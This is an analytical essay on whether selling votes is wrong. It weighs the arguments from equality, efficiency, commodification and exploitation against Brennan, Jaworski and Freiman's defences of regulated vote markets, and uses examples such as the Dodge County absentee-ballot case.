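# Why selling one's vote is held to be wrong: the arguments from inequality, corruption and commodification, and the case for vote markets

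## What it means to sell a vote, and how the question arose

Vote selling means taking money or goods in return for voting as the buyer wishes, or for handing over one's ballot. Nearly every democracy forbids it. The United States bans it in federal elections and in the elections of every state, and the law professor Richard Hasen calls such bans ubiquitous and uncontroversial in *Vote Buying* (2000). Yet buyer and seller both enter the deal willingly and expect to gain, and most societies let willing people trade most things, so a ban needs a justification. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have offered several, which are not always compatible.

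In an election for county commissioner in Dodge County, in the American state of Georgia, two candidates bid for absentee ballots, which voters fill in away from the polling station. Votes sold for between $20 and $40. Voters cast about 11,000 votes, and the margin of victory was 31. The philosopher Christopher Freiman (2014), in *Vote Markets*, takes the case from Hasen as a sign of how little a single vote sells for even in a very close race. One of the sellers might have been a resident with no strong feelings about either candidate, who took $30 and voted as the buyer asked. Both of them would have been happy with the deal, but the thousands of other voters who had to live under the winner had no part in it. Much of the case against vote selling concerns those other voters.

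The Dodge County case was one of vote buying, the existing and usually illegal practice of paying people for their votes. A vote market would be an arrangement in which people may legally buy and sell votes, which is how philosophers generally use the term, according to *Impartiality and democracy*, a paper on political exchange. As Freiman notes, votes now change hands for money only on black markets. Researchers can therefore observe vote buying only under a ban, with its secrecy and risk of prosecution, while the philosophical dispute is mostly over legal markets, of which there is hardly any experience.

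Clientelism is broader than either. In clientelist politics, parties give people private benefits in return for their political support. The benefit may be a job, a sack of rice or help with a permit, and the support may last for years and include attending rallies. No one has to name a price. Some clientelist exchanges are clearly vote sales, while others are closer to patronage or ordinary gratitude, so a finding about clientelism does not automatically apply to a cash sale between strangers.

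A single sale is also different from a market. Shai Agmon (2024), in *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, complains that critics of markets use "commodification", "marketization" and similar words interchangeably. He uses "commodification" only for buying and selling a good, including by barter, and "marketization" for trading it within institutions that operate on a considerable scale, with competition, prices that follow preferences, and a pattern of who ends up with what. On this usage, the resident's $30 deal commodifies her vote even if it is the only such deal in the state. The worry that the rich will buy up votes is about what happens when there are many such deals. Someone who thinks it degrading to put any price on a vote objects even to the single sale, and regulating the market will not meet that objection.

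### Two forms of sale

In a paid performance, the seller keeps her ballot and casts it as the buyer has told her. Freiman takes this account, and a comparison with drug trials, from Jason Brennan, the philosopher who in 2011 defended some vote selling as morally permissible. A drug company that pays a volunteer to take an experimental drug is paying him to use his body in a certain way, and does not come to own it. The buyer of a vote likewise pays the voter to use her ballot in a certain way.

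In a transfer of the ballot, the seller gives up the right to cast it and the buyer casts it along with his own. An absentee ballot could be used for a transfer, if the seller hands it over blank, or for a paid performance, if the seller marks it as told. The secret ballot makes a paid performance hard to enforce but does not hinder a transfer. A buyer who acquires a thousand ballots by transfer openly holds a thousand and one votes, whereas if he pays a thousand people to vote as he says, everybody still casts exactly one vote, though he has decided how a thousand of them went.

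Freiman argues that neither form of vote selling requires the voter to own her vote as property. He is rejecting a quick argument that nobody can sell a vote because nobody owns one as one owns a bicycle. A paid performance plainly involves no ownership of the ballot, just as a drug trial involves no ownership of the volunteer. For the transfer, he points to surrogacy contracts, which move rights over a child from one party to another although neither owns the child. Surrogacy is itself a contested trade, so the comparison does little to show that selling ballots is acceptable. It does show that rights can pass between people without anyone owning what the rights concern, which is all Freiman needs here.

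This helps defenders of vote selling less than it might seem to. A judge does not own her verdicts, yet no one concludes that she may take payment for them. If a vote is a public trust, meaning a power that citizens hold for everyone's benefit, then selling it may be wrong for the same kind of reason. Those who hold this view have to argue from the purpose of the power, because whether a vote is property does not settle whether it may be sold.

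Agmon has a separate category, alienation, for the transfer of a good from one person to another, and objections to alienation apply differently to the two forms. An inalienable good is one that nobody should be able to separate from the person who holds it, and Agmon gives voting as a standard example. An objection on this ground rules out gifts as well as sales. If my vote is inalienable, I may not let my sister cast it, even for free. But the objection does not obviously apply to paid performance, where the seller marks her own ballot. A citizen is free to vote a certain way as a favour to a friend, so anyone who condemns her for doing the same for $30 has to say what is wrong with the payment.

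The definition also covers a voter who accepts money to support the candidate she already prefers, perhaps from a buyer who wrongly thinks she prefers someone else. Most of the literature leaves this case aside. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2022), in *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, finds it interesting but concentrates on sellers who vote against their own ranking of the outcomes. The arguments for and against vote selling mostly concern such sellers, or sellers like the Georgia resident above, who do not much care who wins.

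### Three questions that people run together

One can ask whether a particular seller does wrong in her circumstances, whether a state would do wrong by legalizing such sales, and whether selling or buying a vote should be a crime. Writers on the subject easily move from one question to another, but answering one does not answer the others.

Lippert-Rasmussen, who opposes vote markets, distinguishes whether a person acts wrongly in selling her vote from whether the law should allow the sale. Perhaps a poor person who sells her vote to buy food acts permissibly. She would be using what philosophers call an agent-relative prerogative, the latitude each person has to give her own pressing needs more weight than an impartial observer would. Legalising vote sales could still be wrong. Similarly, a starving man who steals bread may be blameless, but a law that permitted theft would be bad because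 it would apply to everybody, not only to the starving.

Lippert-Rasmussen rejects legal moralism, the doctrine that the mere wrongness of an act is a reason to forbid it. On his view, proving that vote selling is wrong would therefore not by itself justify a ban. He does accept that making a wrongful act rarer counts in favour of a ban, but this reason applies only if a ban would reduce the number of sales.

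He holds that legalising vote sales is wrong "pro tanto", meaning that there is a moral reason against it, typically a weighty one, which stronger reasons could outweigh. His example is a free-market extremist who credibly threatens to set off a doomsday bomb unless the state permits vote sales. He adds that legalisation might not be wrong even in this limited sense if no one then traded votes. Others who share his general outlook could object that it matters what laws express, and that permitting vote sales misrepresents how citizens stand to one another even if nobody sells.

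Defenders of vote sales also differ over whether they are addressing morality or law. Brennan's 2011 claim concerns the morality of buying and selling votes under certain conditions. Freiman argues that the state should not prohibit sales, given suitable institutions. He can therefore grant that voters may have a moral duty to vote for the public good and still deny that the law should enforce it. He defends only the principle, and says that even if his argument succeeds, it leaves open how to set up a vote market and whether to set one up at all.

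A state can reject a legal market in votes without making every sale a crime. Courts can refuse to enforce an agreement without anyone going to prison for making it, and a legislature can punish the buyer but not the seller. Saul Levmore's *Voting with intensity* opens with an imaginary case in which supporters of candidate B, who trails G by 48 to 52 in the polls, promise to give $1 billion to the environmental causes G supports if B wins. Levmore remarks that the promise is probably unenforceable and that making it may even be criminal. A state could change either of these rules without changing the other. It is therefore consistent to think that a hungry seller is blameless, that a legal market would be wrong, and that only the buyer should be prosecuted.

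### From Tobin's remark to the defences of vote sales

A convenient starting point for the modern argument is *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970), in which the American economist James Tobin opposed vote markets but allowed that "any good second year graduate student in economics" could show, in a brief exam answer, that free dealing in votes leaves both sides better off. A seller accepts $30 only if she values it more than her vote, and a buyer pays it only if he values the vote more, so each expects to gain. Tobin did not dispute this proof but objected on other grounds, and Lippert-Rasmussen counts him among those who fear that the rich would buy up the political influence of the poor.

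Robert Dimand's *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (2003), which borrows the title of Tobin's article, places that article within a wider programme of social policy. Like Milton Friedman, Tobin wanted to relieve poverty through a negative income tax, which makes cash payments to people on low incomes, and to leave relative prices to the market. He also wanted certain essential goods to reach people equally and outside the market, even where their incomes differed.

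The political theorist Michael Walzer built his account of justice on a similar thought in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). In the chapter on money, excerpted as *Money and commodities (excerpt from spheres of justice)*, he asks first what money can buy and then how people come to have it, because we cannot tell how much its distribution matters until we know what it can buy. His answer to the first question includes a list of blocked exchanges, trades that a society forbids even between willing parties. According to *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's summary of the chapter, the list includes human beings, criminal justice, the basic freedoms of speech and religion, exemption from military service and jury duty, political office, prizes and honours, and love and friendship. Under the heading of political power and influence, Walzer puts the rule that citizens may not sell their votes,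 nor officials their decisions.

Walzer's list rests on a view of inequality he calls complex equality. He accepts that some people will be richer than others and some will hold higher office, so long as an advantage in one sphere does not give them command over the others. When money buys control over people, he thinks, it has crossed its boundary and become a kind of tyranny. Within that boundary, he sees no harm in a merchant who flatters our desires, provided that the merchant is not selling people, votes or political influence.

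But the list is a weak argument against vote selling. Much of it records what societies already forbid, and a sceptic can accept that record and still ask what justifies it. Some of the items also can't really be bought, since a hired friend is not really a friend and a prize that anyone could buy would soon stop being an honour. A bought vote, however, counts exactly as much as any other, so the block on buying it has to be imposed. The appeal to separate spheres will persuade only those who already agree that money must not enter the sphere of political power.

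Hasen's article of 2000 took up the question of justification directly. He sorted the reasons for banning what he calls core vote buying, the purchase of votes in political elections, under equality, efficiency and inalienability, and found that each depends on debatable assumptions about voting and the political system. Levmore's summary puts them in plain terms:

- **Equality:** wealthy people would turn their money into political advantage.
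- **Efficiency:** a market in votes would make winning office more expensive, and winners would then be under more pressure to extract payments from interest groups or to divert resources from the common good.
- **Inalienability:** voting is a collective act worth more than the sum of the individual votes, and something goes missing when one person sells her part in it for private gain. Levmore calls this the anti-commodification argument.

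Hasen's classification had a practical purpose, because many lawful or tolerated practices look a little like vote buying. He examined five: legislators trading votes with one another, the buying of votes in corporate elections, payments for turning out, campaign promises and contributions, and voting in special district elections. In his view, deciding whether to forbid any of them requires asking whether the reasons against core vote buying apply, because resemblance alone is not enough.

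Levmore thought the three reasons "plausible, but somewhat flimsy". He answered the equality argument by observing that the law already lets money into politics through campaign contributions, and that poor citizens might gain from having something new to sell. He answered the efficiency argument by saying that self-interested officials will take as much as they can whatever their campaigns cost, but that reply fails if a costly race pushes them to take more. He found the anti-commodification argument somewhat circular, since people would probably lose their distaste for vote sales if they learned that sales helped the poor. He allowed that part of the argument might not depend on consequences, but thought that part difficult to isolate. Several later philosophers have tried to isolate it.

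For a long time few scholars defended vote selling. In 1982 Justice William Brennan of the US Supreme Court wrote that no democracy worthy of the name chooses its leaders by "auction or barter". Michael Sandel in 2000 and Debra Satz in 2010, both critics of markets in civic goods, each wrote that no one defends the outright sale of votes. That was not quite true, since Lippert-Rasmussen cites a qualified defence by Kochin and Kochin from 1998 and lists Walter Block, who wrote in 2007, among the dissenters. The sustained philosophical case began with the philosopher Jason Brennan's work of 2011, and Freiman's argument for legalisation followed in 2014. In *Markets without Limits*, Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski then generalised the point, claiming, as they put it in *If You May Do It for Free* for Cato Unbound, that whatever one may do for free one may also do for money.

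Despite these defences, a large majority of the philosophers who have examined the matter still think it pro tanto wrong to legalise vote markets, according to Lippert-Rasmussen. The question has nonetheless become a regular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016, revised February 2025) includes the buying, trading and selling of votes among its six main topics. The two sides are also closer than the slogans suggest. Brennan and James Stacey Taylor, another defender, each set strict conditions on permissible sales, and Freiman would let the state cap both the price of a vote and the amount that anyone spends on votes. These writers defend a regulated market, so an objection that applies only to an unregulated one does not count against their proposals.

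## The case for letting people sell their votes

The broadest argument for vote selling is about markets in general, and votes come in as one case among many. In *Markets without Limits* (2016), Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski put their view in one conditional: "If you may do it for free, then you may do it for money." Their chapter *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money* gives a longer version. If a person may have, use and dispose of something that does not belong to someone else, then, special circumstances aside, she may also buy and sell it. Anyone who wants to keep a good off the market therefore has to show that the sale itself causes the wrong or adds to it. (Jason Brennan teaches at Georgetown University and is not the Justice Brennan who rejected "auction or barter".)

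Under this markets-without-limits thesis, many sales are still wrong. Nobody may sell child pornography, because nobody may possess it. Brennan and Jaworski call this the Principle of Wrongful Possession and believe that everyone in the debate accepts it. They also agree that circumstances can make it wrong to sell something ordinary. A shop should not sell or give a baseball bat to a man who has just said he will beat his girlfriend to death with it, though shops may sell bats in general. Brennan and Jaworski deny only that some things people may own and give away are by their nature wrong to sell.

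Most people would put votes in that class. In one of the chapter's cases, set on election day in November 2016, Mary does not plan to vote. Her friend Natalie, a long-time activist, offers her $100 to vote a straight Democratic ticket, and Mary takes the money and votes as agreed. Brennan and Jaworski expect most readers to condemn the deal even assuming it harms no one. They see nothing wrong with it, provided that Mary could permissibly have voted that way without being paid.

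### What people sell and how they sell it

In their essay for Cato Unbound, Brennan and Jaworski say they think that many objections to selling a thing are objections to one way of selling it. Sellers can offer the same good at auction or at a fixed price, and a state can cap the price or restrict the trade to licence holders. To refute Brennan and Jaworski, a critic would have to find something that people may have, use or exchange for free but not for money. She would also have to show that her objection is "design-insensitive", meaning that no way of organising the market would meet it.

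The fear that rich buyers would take over elections fails this test if a cap on spending would prevent this. An objection to putting any price on a vote might pass, because every market has prices. The thesis is also compatible with very strict regulation, and Brennan and Jaworski say that a convinced social democrat could accept the whole thesis.

Brennan and Jaworski (2020) later built this point into their thesis. *If you can do it for free, there's some way to do it for money* is their reply to Geoffrey Hodgson, a reviewer who claimed to have found counterexamples. They write that if it is permissible to give something away, there is "some realistic and plausible way of structuring a market" in which it is permissible to sell it.

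The word "some" makes the claim much weaker. The slogan was about acts, and on a natural reading it implied that Mary's $100 deal was permissible as it stood. The restatement claims only that at least one market design is acceptable. If a state tried thirty designs for a market in votes and twenty-nine of them ruined its elections, the thesis would still be true as long as the thirtieth was acceptable. It therefore does not justify any actual sale, and someone who accepts it can consistently condemn every vote sale that has ever taken place. The change is smaller than it looks, since the design test in the Cato Unbound essay already implied this limit. But a reader who knows only the slogan will think that Brennan and Jaworski have defended far more than they have.

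The requirement that the market be "realistic and plausible" makes the thesis harder to defend, because a market that works only in a thought experiment no longer counts. The law professor Ilya Somin, who agrees with the thesis in general, had already objected on these lines to applying it to votes. He grants that vote buying should be legal in some conceivable circumstances, perhaps if a body like the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, paid citizens to make better decisions. But nearly all the vote buying in history, he says, has rewarded people for serving the buyer's narrow interest or for following a party line without thinking. A law that allowed only the good kind would need an official definition of a good reason to vote, and he trusts no government to write one fairly. He concludes that a complete ban is probably better than any feasible alternative.

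Somin aimed this objection at the earlier slogan, but it works better against the later restatement. Someone can defend the slogan even if good vote markets are unlikely, but to defend the restatement they have to describe one that could work. Brennan and Jaworski might answer that a scheme can be realistic without being likely to come about. That seems right, but they would still have to describe the scheme.

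### When a voter may take the money

The "if" in the slogan matters a great deal for votes, because Jason Brennan thinks people often should not vote as they do, even for free. In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), he argues against the popular beliefs that every citizen has a duty to vote, that any sincere vote is acceptable, and that selling a vote is inherently wrong. According to his publisher's description, Brennan holds that most citizens have no duty to vote, but that those who do vote must decide on sound evidence and aim at the common good rather than their own interest. On his view, people who cannot meet this standard should not vote.

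Brennan argues that a careless vote can be wrong even though a single vote almost never changes the result. In an example he repeats in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hundred shooters are about to kill an innocent child, and any one of the bullets would be enough. They invite a bystander to fire too. His shot would make no difference, yet most people think it would be wrong to fire. Brennan infers that people should not take part in collective harms when they can easily avoid doing so. On his view, bad voting is such a harm, and people can easily avoid taking part by not voting.

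The argument about payment is that a ballot has the same effect on other citizens whether or not somebody paid for it, so payment does not change whether it is permissible to vote a certain way. Brennan suggests judging sales case by case, according to how the seller votes. His encyclopedia entry, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) praised as a summary of the debates, gives two examples. In one, someone pays indifferent people to vote for women's rights. In the other, someone who thinks turnout is too low pays a well-informed person to vote her conscience. Brennan sees no reason to think either buyer has done wrong rather than performed a small public service.

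This permission is narrow. The resident of Dodge County who sold her vote for $30 did so because she had no strong feelings about the candidates. If that was because she knew little about them, then on Brennan's principle she should not have voted at all, paid or unpaid. If she had studied both and found them equally good, she could have voted for either and kept the money. Mary's deal is also harder to justify than it first seems, because a straight ticket covers every partisan office on the ballot. She would need good grounds for the whole list, and the story leaves out what she knows.

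Brennan's principle also rarely allows payment to change which candidate a person votes for, though many buyers want to do that. A voter with good reason to think candidate A would serve the common good better may not take money to vote for B. Money may bring an informed person to the polls, or tip her between options she reasonably thinks are about equal. Since most voters are badly informed, as Brennan's entry reports, only a small part of the electorate could permissibly sell their votes. Even they could not firmly commit to a deal, because a seller who learned on the way to the polling station that the buyer's candidate was a crook would have to break it.

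One difficulty with Brennan's standard is that it is unclear what "the common good" consists of, as *The Ethics of Voting*, a reference article that shares its title with his book, points out. The article also describes a "restricted" defence of vote markets, which requires a purchased vote to go to what the buyer is justified in thinking best for everyone. Brennan places the duty on the voter instead. The difference matters when an informed buyer pays an ignorant seller. Her vote may be a good one, but she cannot know this unless she has reason to trust the buyer's judgement.

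Critics can also deny that payment leaves the vote morally unchanged. Suppose a doctor prescribes the right drug, but the manufacturer paid her to prescribe it. Most people would still object, because she would have had the same incentive if the drug had been the wrong one. Brennan could reply that this is an objection to bad votes that payment may cause elsewhere, not to a good vote that someone was paid to cast. The reply works if voters owe one another only good votes, but it fails if they also owe one another votes cast for the right reasons, as people who regard the vote as a public trust tend to believe.

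### Freiman's reasons for legalisation

Brennan accepts that citizens have a legal right to cast votes that they ought not to cast. Freiman, who is concerned with the law, gives four prima facie reasons for legalising vote markets, meaning reasons that count in favour unless something outweighs or undermines them.

Freiman begins with the argument that a vote sale benefits both buyer and seller, which Tobin had conceded in his remark about the graduate student. The economist Greg Mankiw objects that other people may lose, and Freiman reproduces his example. Three voters are deciding on a public project that costs $9, which a $3 tax on each of them would pay for. Andy values the project at $8, and Ben and Carl do not value it at all. They vote it down, which is efficient because the project costs more than it is worth. If Andy buys Ben's vote for $4, the project passes. After the tax and the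 vote sale, Andy and Ben are each $1 better off and Carl is $3 worse off, a net loss of $1.

Freiman replies, following Sandel, that this objection would also rule out acts nobody wants to ban. If Andy had persuaded Ben without paying him, Carl would still have lost $3, and nobody wants to forbid persuasion. Freiman then gives a case in which Andy has no influence on Ben. If both men valued the project at $4 and voted for it unprompted, each would gain $1 and Carl would lose $3, exactly as with the sale. A loss to third parties is therefore not enough to justify banning a political act.

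He is right about that, but his reply does not fully restore the first reason. Free exchange has a good reputation because a deal such as buying an apple for a quarter affects hardly anyone except the buyer and seller. A vote buyer typically wants to influence an election that will affect everybody, so the agreement between buyer and seller is weak evidence that the deal does good overall. Whether it does depends on how much each person gains or loses. Had Andy valued the project at $10, the same sale would have left the three of them $1 better off in total, and Mankiw accepts that vote sales can sometimes be efficient.

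Freiman's second reason is what he calls the presumption of voter liberty. States let citizens vote selfishly, and even for openly racist candidates, and count those votes. He infers that citizens are presumptively free to use their votes as they see fit, and that anyone who would stop a sale has to justify the interference. He borrows from David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy who argued that knowing better than other people does not give anyone authority over them. Estlund asks, "You might be right, but what makes you boss?", and a vote seller can put the same question to someone who warns her that the sale will lead to bad government.

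Freiman says this only shifts the burden of proof, and he mentions that one could meet it by arguing that a person willing to sell her vote misunderstands what a vote is for. Estlund's question can also be used against vote markets. A citizen who votes for a bad reason uses the same share of power as everyone else, but a buyer who controls a thousand votes uses far more, and the people who must live under the result can ask what makes him boss. The liberty to vote badly does not obviously include the liberty to let somebody else accumulate votes.

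Freiman's third reason is that vote sales resemble practices the law already tolerates, such as vote trading among legislators and campaign promises of subsidies. The strength of this reason depends on how close the resemblance is.

### Intensity of preference

An ordinary election records which candidate each voter prefers, but not how strongly. Several economists have argued that a vote market would take strength of preference into account, and Freiman gives this as his remaining reason for allowing one. He imagines that 50.01 per cent of the electorate barely supports candidate A and would switch if they thought A slightly worse. The other 49.99 per cent support B so strongly that they will all emigrate if A wins. A wins, although it would plausibly be better if B did.

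Some invented numbers show how a market would change the result. Suppose that ten million people vote, 5,001,000 for A and 4,999,000 for B. Each A supporter would pay $1 to see A win, and each B supporter would pay $1,000 to see B win. B's supporters need 1,001 people to switch. At $30 a vote, this costs them $30,030, or less than a cent each. Every seller gives up something she values at $1 and receives $30. The remaining 4,999,999 supporters of A lose $1 each and receive nothing, but their total loss of about $5 million is far smaller than the gain of about $5 billion to B's side. With the 51 to 49 split that Freiman uses in a shorter version of the argument, B's side would need 100,001 votes, at a cost of about 61 cents per supporter, which is still trivial beside the $1,000 each has at stake.

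The example identifies a real defect of majority rule, but Freiman mentions two remedies besides a market. In a Borda count, voters rank the candidates and each rank earns points. In approval voting, they may support as many candidates as they like. With only two candidates, a Borda count gives the same result as a plain vote. Approval voting could help if enough of A's lukewarm supporters also approved of B. Freiman favors the market because voters can express much finer differences in strength of preference through prices. It is less clear that elections should measure strength of preference, since a minority may be just as passionate about an unjust cause.

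Freiman's story also fits badly with Brennan's ethics. An A supporter who switches to B merely for $30 is voting for the candidate she thinks is worse, which Brennan would condemn. If she instead reasons that a win for B is better for the country as a whole, given how much B's supporters care, then she should vote for B without being paid, if she votes at all. Freiman adds that the market would suit a voter who is indifferent to the result, because any outcome satisfies her equally. Brennan's encyclopedia entry reports an argument by Sheehy that it is unfair for indifferent people to vote, since they may swing the result against the majority of those who care.

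The most damaging objection is that willingness to pay measures wealth as well as strength of feeling. A retired factory owner with a slight preference for B might spend $500 on votes without noticing, while a cleaner who will lose her health cover if B wins might have only $20 to spare. Judged by spending, his preference would look twenty-five times as strong as hers. The same thing can happen across a whole electorate. If B's supporters are rich and mildly inclined towards him, and A's supporters are poor and desperate, B's side could still outspend A's, and the prices would look the same as in Freiman's original story.

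Freiman admits that a vote market would track strength of preference less well in an unequal society than in an equal one. He replies that votes would sell for too little to tempt the poor irresistibly, and points to the caps he would allow on prices and spending. The low price may calm fears about temptation, but it doesn't make payments a better measure of strength of preference. The caps help more, but they weaken the argument that the market tracks how strongly people feel. If nobody may spend more than $100, someone who would give up everything for an outcome and someone who is merely keen on it both stop at $100, and the market no longer distinguishes them. A looser cap would reveal more of that difference but also give wealth more influence. Redistributing income would ease this conflict, but few existing societies come close to the equality that would remove it.

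Freiman leaves open whether any state should set up a vote market, because deciding that would require evidence about the effects of legal sales. To get round the secret ballot, he imagines that buyers and the people they pay to vote a certain way might agree to give up their anonymity, much as some campaign donors must. If that proved unacceptable, he would fall back on letting sellers transfer the ballot itself. His prima facie case also depends on his replies to the objections, and *Against Vote Markets*, a response to his paper, attacks his reply to the equality argument.

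## Sellers in need: vulnerability and unequal bargaining power

The proof that a vote sale leaves both sides better off works just as well when the seller is desperate. Suppose that one of the Dodge County residents who sold an absentee ballot for $30 was a tenant facing eviction. Many people would still think worse of this sale than of one by a retired dentist who didn't need the money. They would say that the buyer took advantage of the tenant, or that the law should have protected her.

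Debra Satz (2010), in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, offers a theory of the markets that provoke this reaction, which she calls noxious. She asks whether a market undermines the conditions people need to treat one another as equals. She thinks economists focus too narrowly on efficiency, and many egalitarians on the distribution of income before the trade. A noxious market has at least one of four features: weak agency or vulnerability among the people who trade, or extreme harm to individuals or to society as a result. Each is a matter of degree, and a high score on one may be enough to make a market noxious. Satz sets no numerical threshold and accepts that reasonable people will disagree about particular markets.

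### The four marks and the sale of a vote

A market shows weak agency when some participants know too little about what they are trading or the consequences, or when others trade on their behalf. Satz doubts, for example, that a woman who has never been pregnant can know what it will mean to sell the right to the child she bears. The tenant, however, knows what a ballot is and what $30 will buy. Her sale is also completed within days, whereas Satz thinks harmful mistakes are most likely when a long time passes between a deal and its completion. The tenant may know little about the candidates, but so do many people who vote without being paid. It would be fair to speak of weak agency if a man sold his elderly parents' absentee ballots for them.

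Satz also says a market has an agency problem when it seriously affects people who take no part in it. Every vote sale meets that standard, since the winner governs everyone in the county. But these effects have nothing to do with how well the seller understands her choice, so it is clearer to call them harm to others.

By vulnerability, Satz means that one side needs the deal so badly, or has so few alternatives, that she will accept almost any terms, like a very poor person who sells an asset at a fire-sale price. This describes the tenant but not the dentist, and he is not unusual. Many people think that only the desperate would sell a kidney, but votes are different, because plenty of comfortable citizens don't use theirs and could easily part with one for the price of lunch. Poor people may well be more likely to sell, but a person doesn't have to be poor to want to.

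Satz judges whether a market causes extreme harm to individuals by asking whether it leaves someone's basic interests unmet. Following the economist Amartya Sen, she includes welfare interests, which concern a person's overall good, and agency interests, which concern her ability to take part in decisions that bear on that good. Selling her vote does not damage the tenant's welfare, and the $30 helps a little. The sale does reduce her agency, because a vote is one of the few means she has of taking part in decisions about the county. But *Selling Votes* (2012), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, questions how giving up a vote in one election could permanently cripple anyone's status as a free citizen, given that the law lets people stay at home. A contract signing away all the tenant's votes for life would come much closer to extreme harm.

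Vote markets best fit Satz's category of extreme harm to society, which covers markets that undermine the framework people need to deal with one another as equals, especially by damaging their equal standing as citizens who make laws together. She argues that a vote market would predictably give the rich disproportionate power, because the poor would be far more likely to sell. Marc Fleurbaey's review of her book, *Debra Satz, Why Some Things Should not Be for Sale*, describes the result as a two-tier society, in which some members put themselves in a lower category by selling their right to a say in collective life. This harm comes from many sales together, even if no seller gets a bad bargain.

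### Exploiting the seller and harming everyone else

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of her weakness, so the victim of exploitation is the seller. A sale can also harm third parties, who never agreed to it. Either can happen without the other. If the tenant's vote goes to a candidate who then governs well, the buyer may have exploited her without harming anyone else. If the dentist sells his vote to a crook who wins by one vote, the whole county suffers, although nobody exploited the dentist.

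The usual worry about kidney sales is exploitation. In a passage that appears in *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People*, Janet Radcliffe-Richards and her colleagues, who defend such sales, say the most common objection is that poor vendors need protection from the greedy rich. Critics of kidney sales have little choice but to start from the seller, since the other person most affected is a patient who may live because of the sale. Critics of vote sales can also point to the thousands of other people affected.

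Changing the price is one way to tell the two objections apart. If the law set a minimum of $300 a vote, the tenant would get ten times as much, and the complaint that the buyer paid her too little would be much weaker. But her neighbours would be no better off if the same candidate still won in the same way.

Freiman would allow caps on vote prices, but a cap would not protect a tenant facing eviction from exploitation, because a buyer exploits a needy seller by paying too little and a cap keeps the price down. Anyone who worries about both temptation and exploitation needs a price high enough to be fair but low enough for the seller to refuse, and there may be no such price for this tenant.

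### What a ban takes from the seller

Defenders of these markets answer the worry about exploitation by arguing that if poor people would choose to sell, a ban makes them worse off, at least in their own eyes, and paternalistically replaces their judgement with other people's. Simon Rippon sets out this argument for organ sales in *Imposing options on people in poverty*, although he opposes such sales. The tenant's case looks the same. If the police stop the sale, she keeps her ballot but still owes the rent. Somebody worried about her poverty would do better to help her pay it.

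Satz accepts much of this. She thinks the remedy should match the defect, so weak agency calls for more information, and vulnerability calls for redistributing income or for an alternative to the market. She also warns that a ban can be worse than the market, judged by the values that motivated the ban. Heroin and cocaine have thriving black markets, and so do kidneys, though almost every country forbids their sale. A tenant who sells her vote illegally cannot go to court if the buyer doesn't pay, and she may be prosecuted herself.

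A black market in votes may be easier to prevent than one in heroin. Satz attributes the persistence of the drug trade to its low transaction costs and to how easily buyers and sellers can enforce their deals. The secret ballot makes deals over votes harder to enforce, and one reason Satz gives for using it is that it protects poor people from pressure to sell. It does not protect voters with absentee ballots, which the Dodge County candidates were bidding for.

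Satz's discussion of child labour suggests how a ban might help the tenant even though it costs her $30. A single poor family may gain by sending a child to work, but when many families do it, adult wages fall and poor parents can hardly avoid sending their children too. A law that binds every family therefore changes the choices each one has. Similarly, if most poor tenants in the county sell their votes, the commissioner has little reason to care about evictions, and that may cost each tenant far more than $30. A ban on everyone might therefore leave our tenant better off, even though a ban on her alone would leave her worse off. I think this is the best answer to the lost-option reply, but it works only if enough people would sell.

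Rippon argues that a legal option to sell can harm poor people whether or not they use it. Thaysen and Sønderholm (2024), in *Organ Markets, Options, and an Over-Inclusiveness Objection*, explain this by comparing a kidney to a Ferrari. People normally cannot declare bankruptcy and keep a Ferrari, and if kidneys could be sold legally, courts and benefits offices might expect a poor person to sell one before asking for help. A vote worth $30 would be too small an asset for a benefits office to bother with, but a landlord might offer to waive a late fee in return for a tenant's ballot, and she would find it harder to refuse if the offer were legal. Satz makes a similar point about the *Titanic*. If passengers may buy cheaper tickets that carry no place in a lifeboat, employers can demand that their staff travel that way.

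Thaysen and Sønderholm reply that Rippon's argument applies too widely, because any legal way of raising money creates some pressure to use it. They imagine Miguel, an unemployed man in Acapulco, who would come under pressure to take farm work in California if American law let him. About one kidney donor in 3,000 dies from the operation. Roughly one crop worker in 4,800 was killed on the job in the United States in 2020, so two years of crop work are more dangerous than donating a kidney. Yet few people would say that Miguel is better off because immigration law keeps him out.

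Rippon argues that organs are special because a market would impose life-changing risks on the poor and because it is important to control intrusions into one's own body. Selling a vote involves neither such risks nor such intrusions, so an opponent would have to explain why pressure to sell a vote is worse than pressure to sell a car. The natural answer, that citizens should hold votes equally, is not an objection about the seller's poverty. Thaysen and Sønderholm attribute the problem to means-testing, which a state can reform without banning the sale. Similarly, a state could forbid landlords and employers to ask for votes without forbidding every sale.

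### Taylor's constraining options

The lost-option reply assumes that an extra option makes a person freer, or at least no less free. James Stacey Taylor denies this in *Autonomy, Vote Buying, and Constraining Options* (2016). He criticizes Freiman's presumption of voter liberty, which he treats as a version of the common argument that autonomy has great moral value and that taking options away makes it harder to exercise.

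Taylor rejects the claim about options. Some options are "constraining", meaning that taking one is likely to leave a person less able to exercise her autonomy. The usual examples are selling oneself into slavery and, for an addict, taking the drug. Taylor holds that selling one's vote in a legal market is also constraining.

Slavery fits the definition exactly, since a slave loses nearly every later choice, whereas a vote seller loses one choice on one day and can vote again at the next election. Her ballot would almost certainly not have changed the result, so she will probably live under the same laws whether she sells it or not. She would give up the same say by abstaining, and few people think that abstaining makes anyone less autonomous.

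Taylor's claim is more plausible for someone who sells at every election and gets used to leaving public affairs to the buyer, or for a community where most people sell. But in such a community, each person loses control over her life mainly because her neighbours sell, whereas a constraining option is supposed to harm the person who takes it.

Even if Taylor is right, he has only removed one reason for allowing vote sales, and a ban would still need a justification. A student newspaper report, Coppinger's *Buy my vote, philosophy prof says* (2011), describes him arguing for legal vote markets at a college politics forum, and he has since defended them under restrictions. His argument about autonomy also does not depend on poverty, because if selling a vote makes people less autonomous, it does so for the dentist as well as the tenant.

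### If every seller were comfortably off

Suppose Dodge County abolished poverty. Everyone has a decent income, some savings and a clear idea of what a vote can do, but a few people still sell their votes because they do not care who wins. Buyers can no longer exploit the tenant's need. If need were the only objection, the county should now legalise vote sales. Many opponents would still refuse, which suggests that poverty is not their main reason for opposing them.

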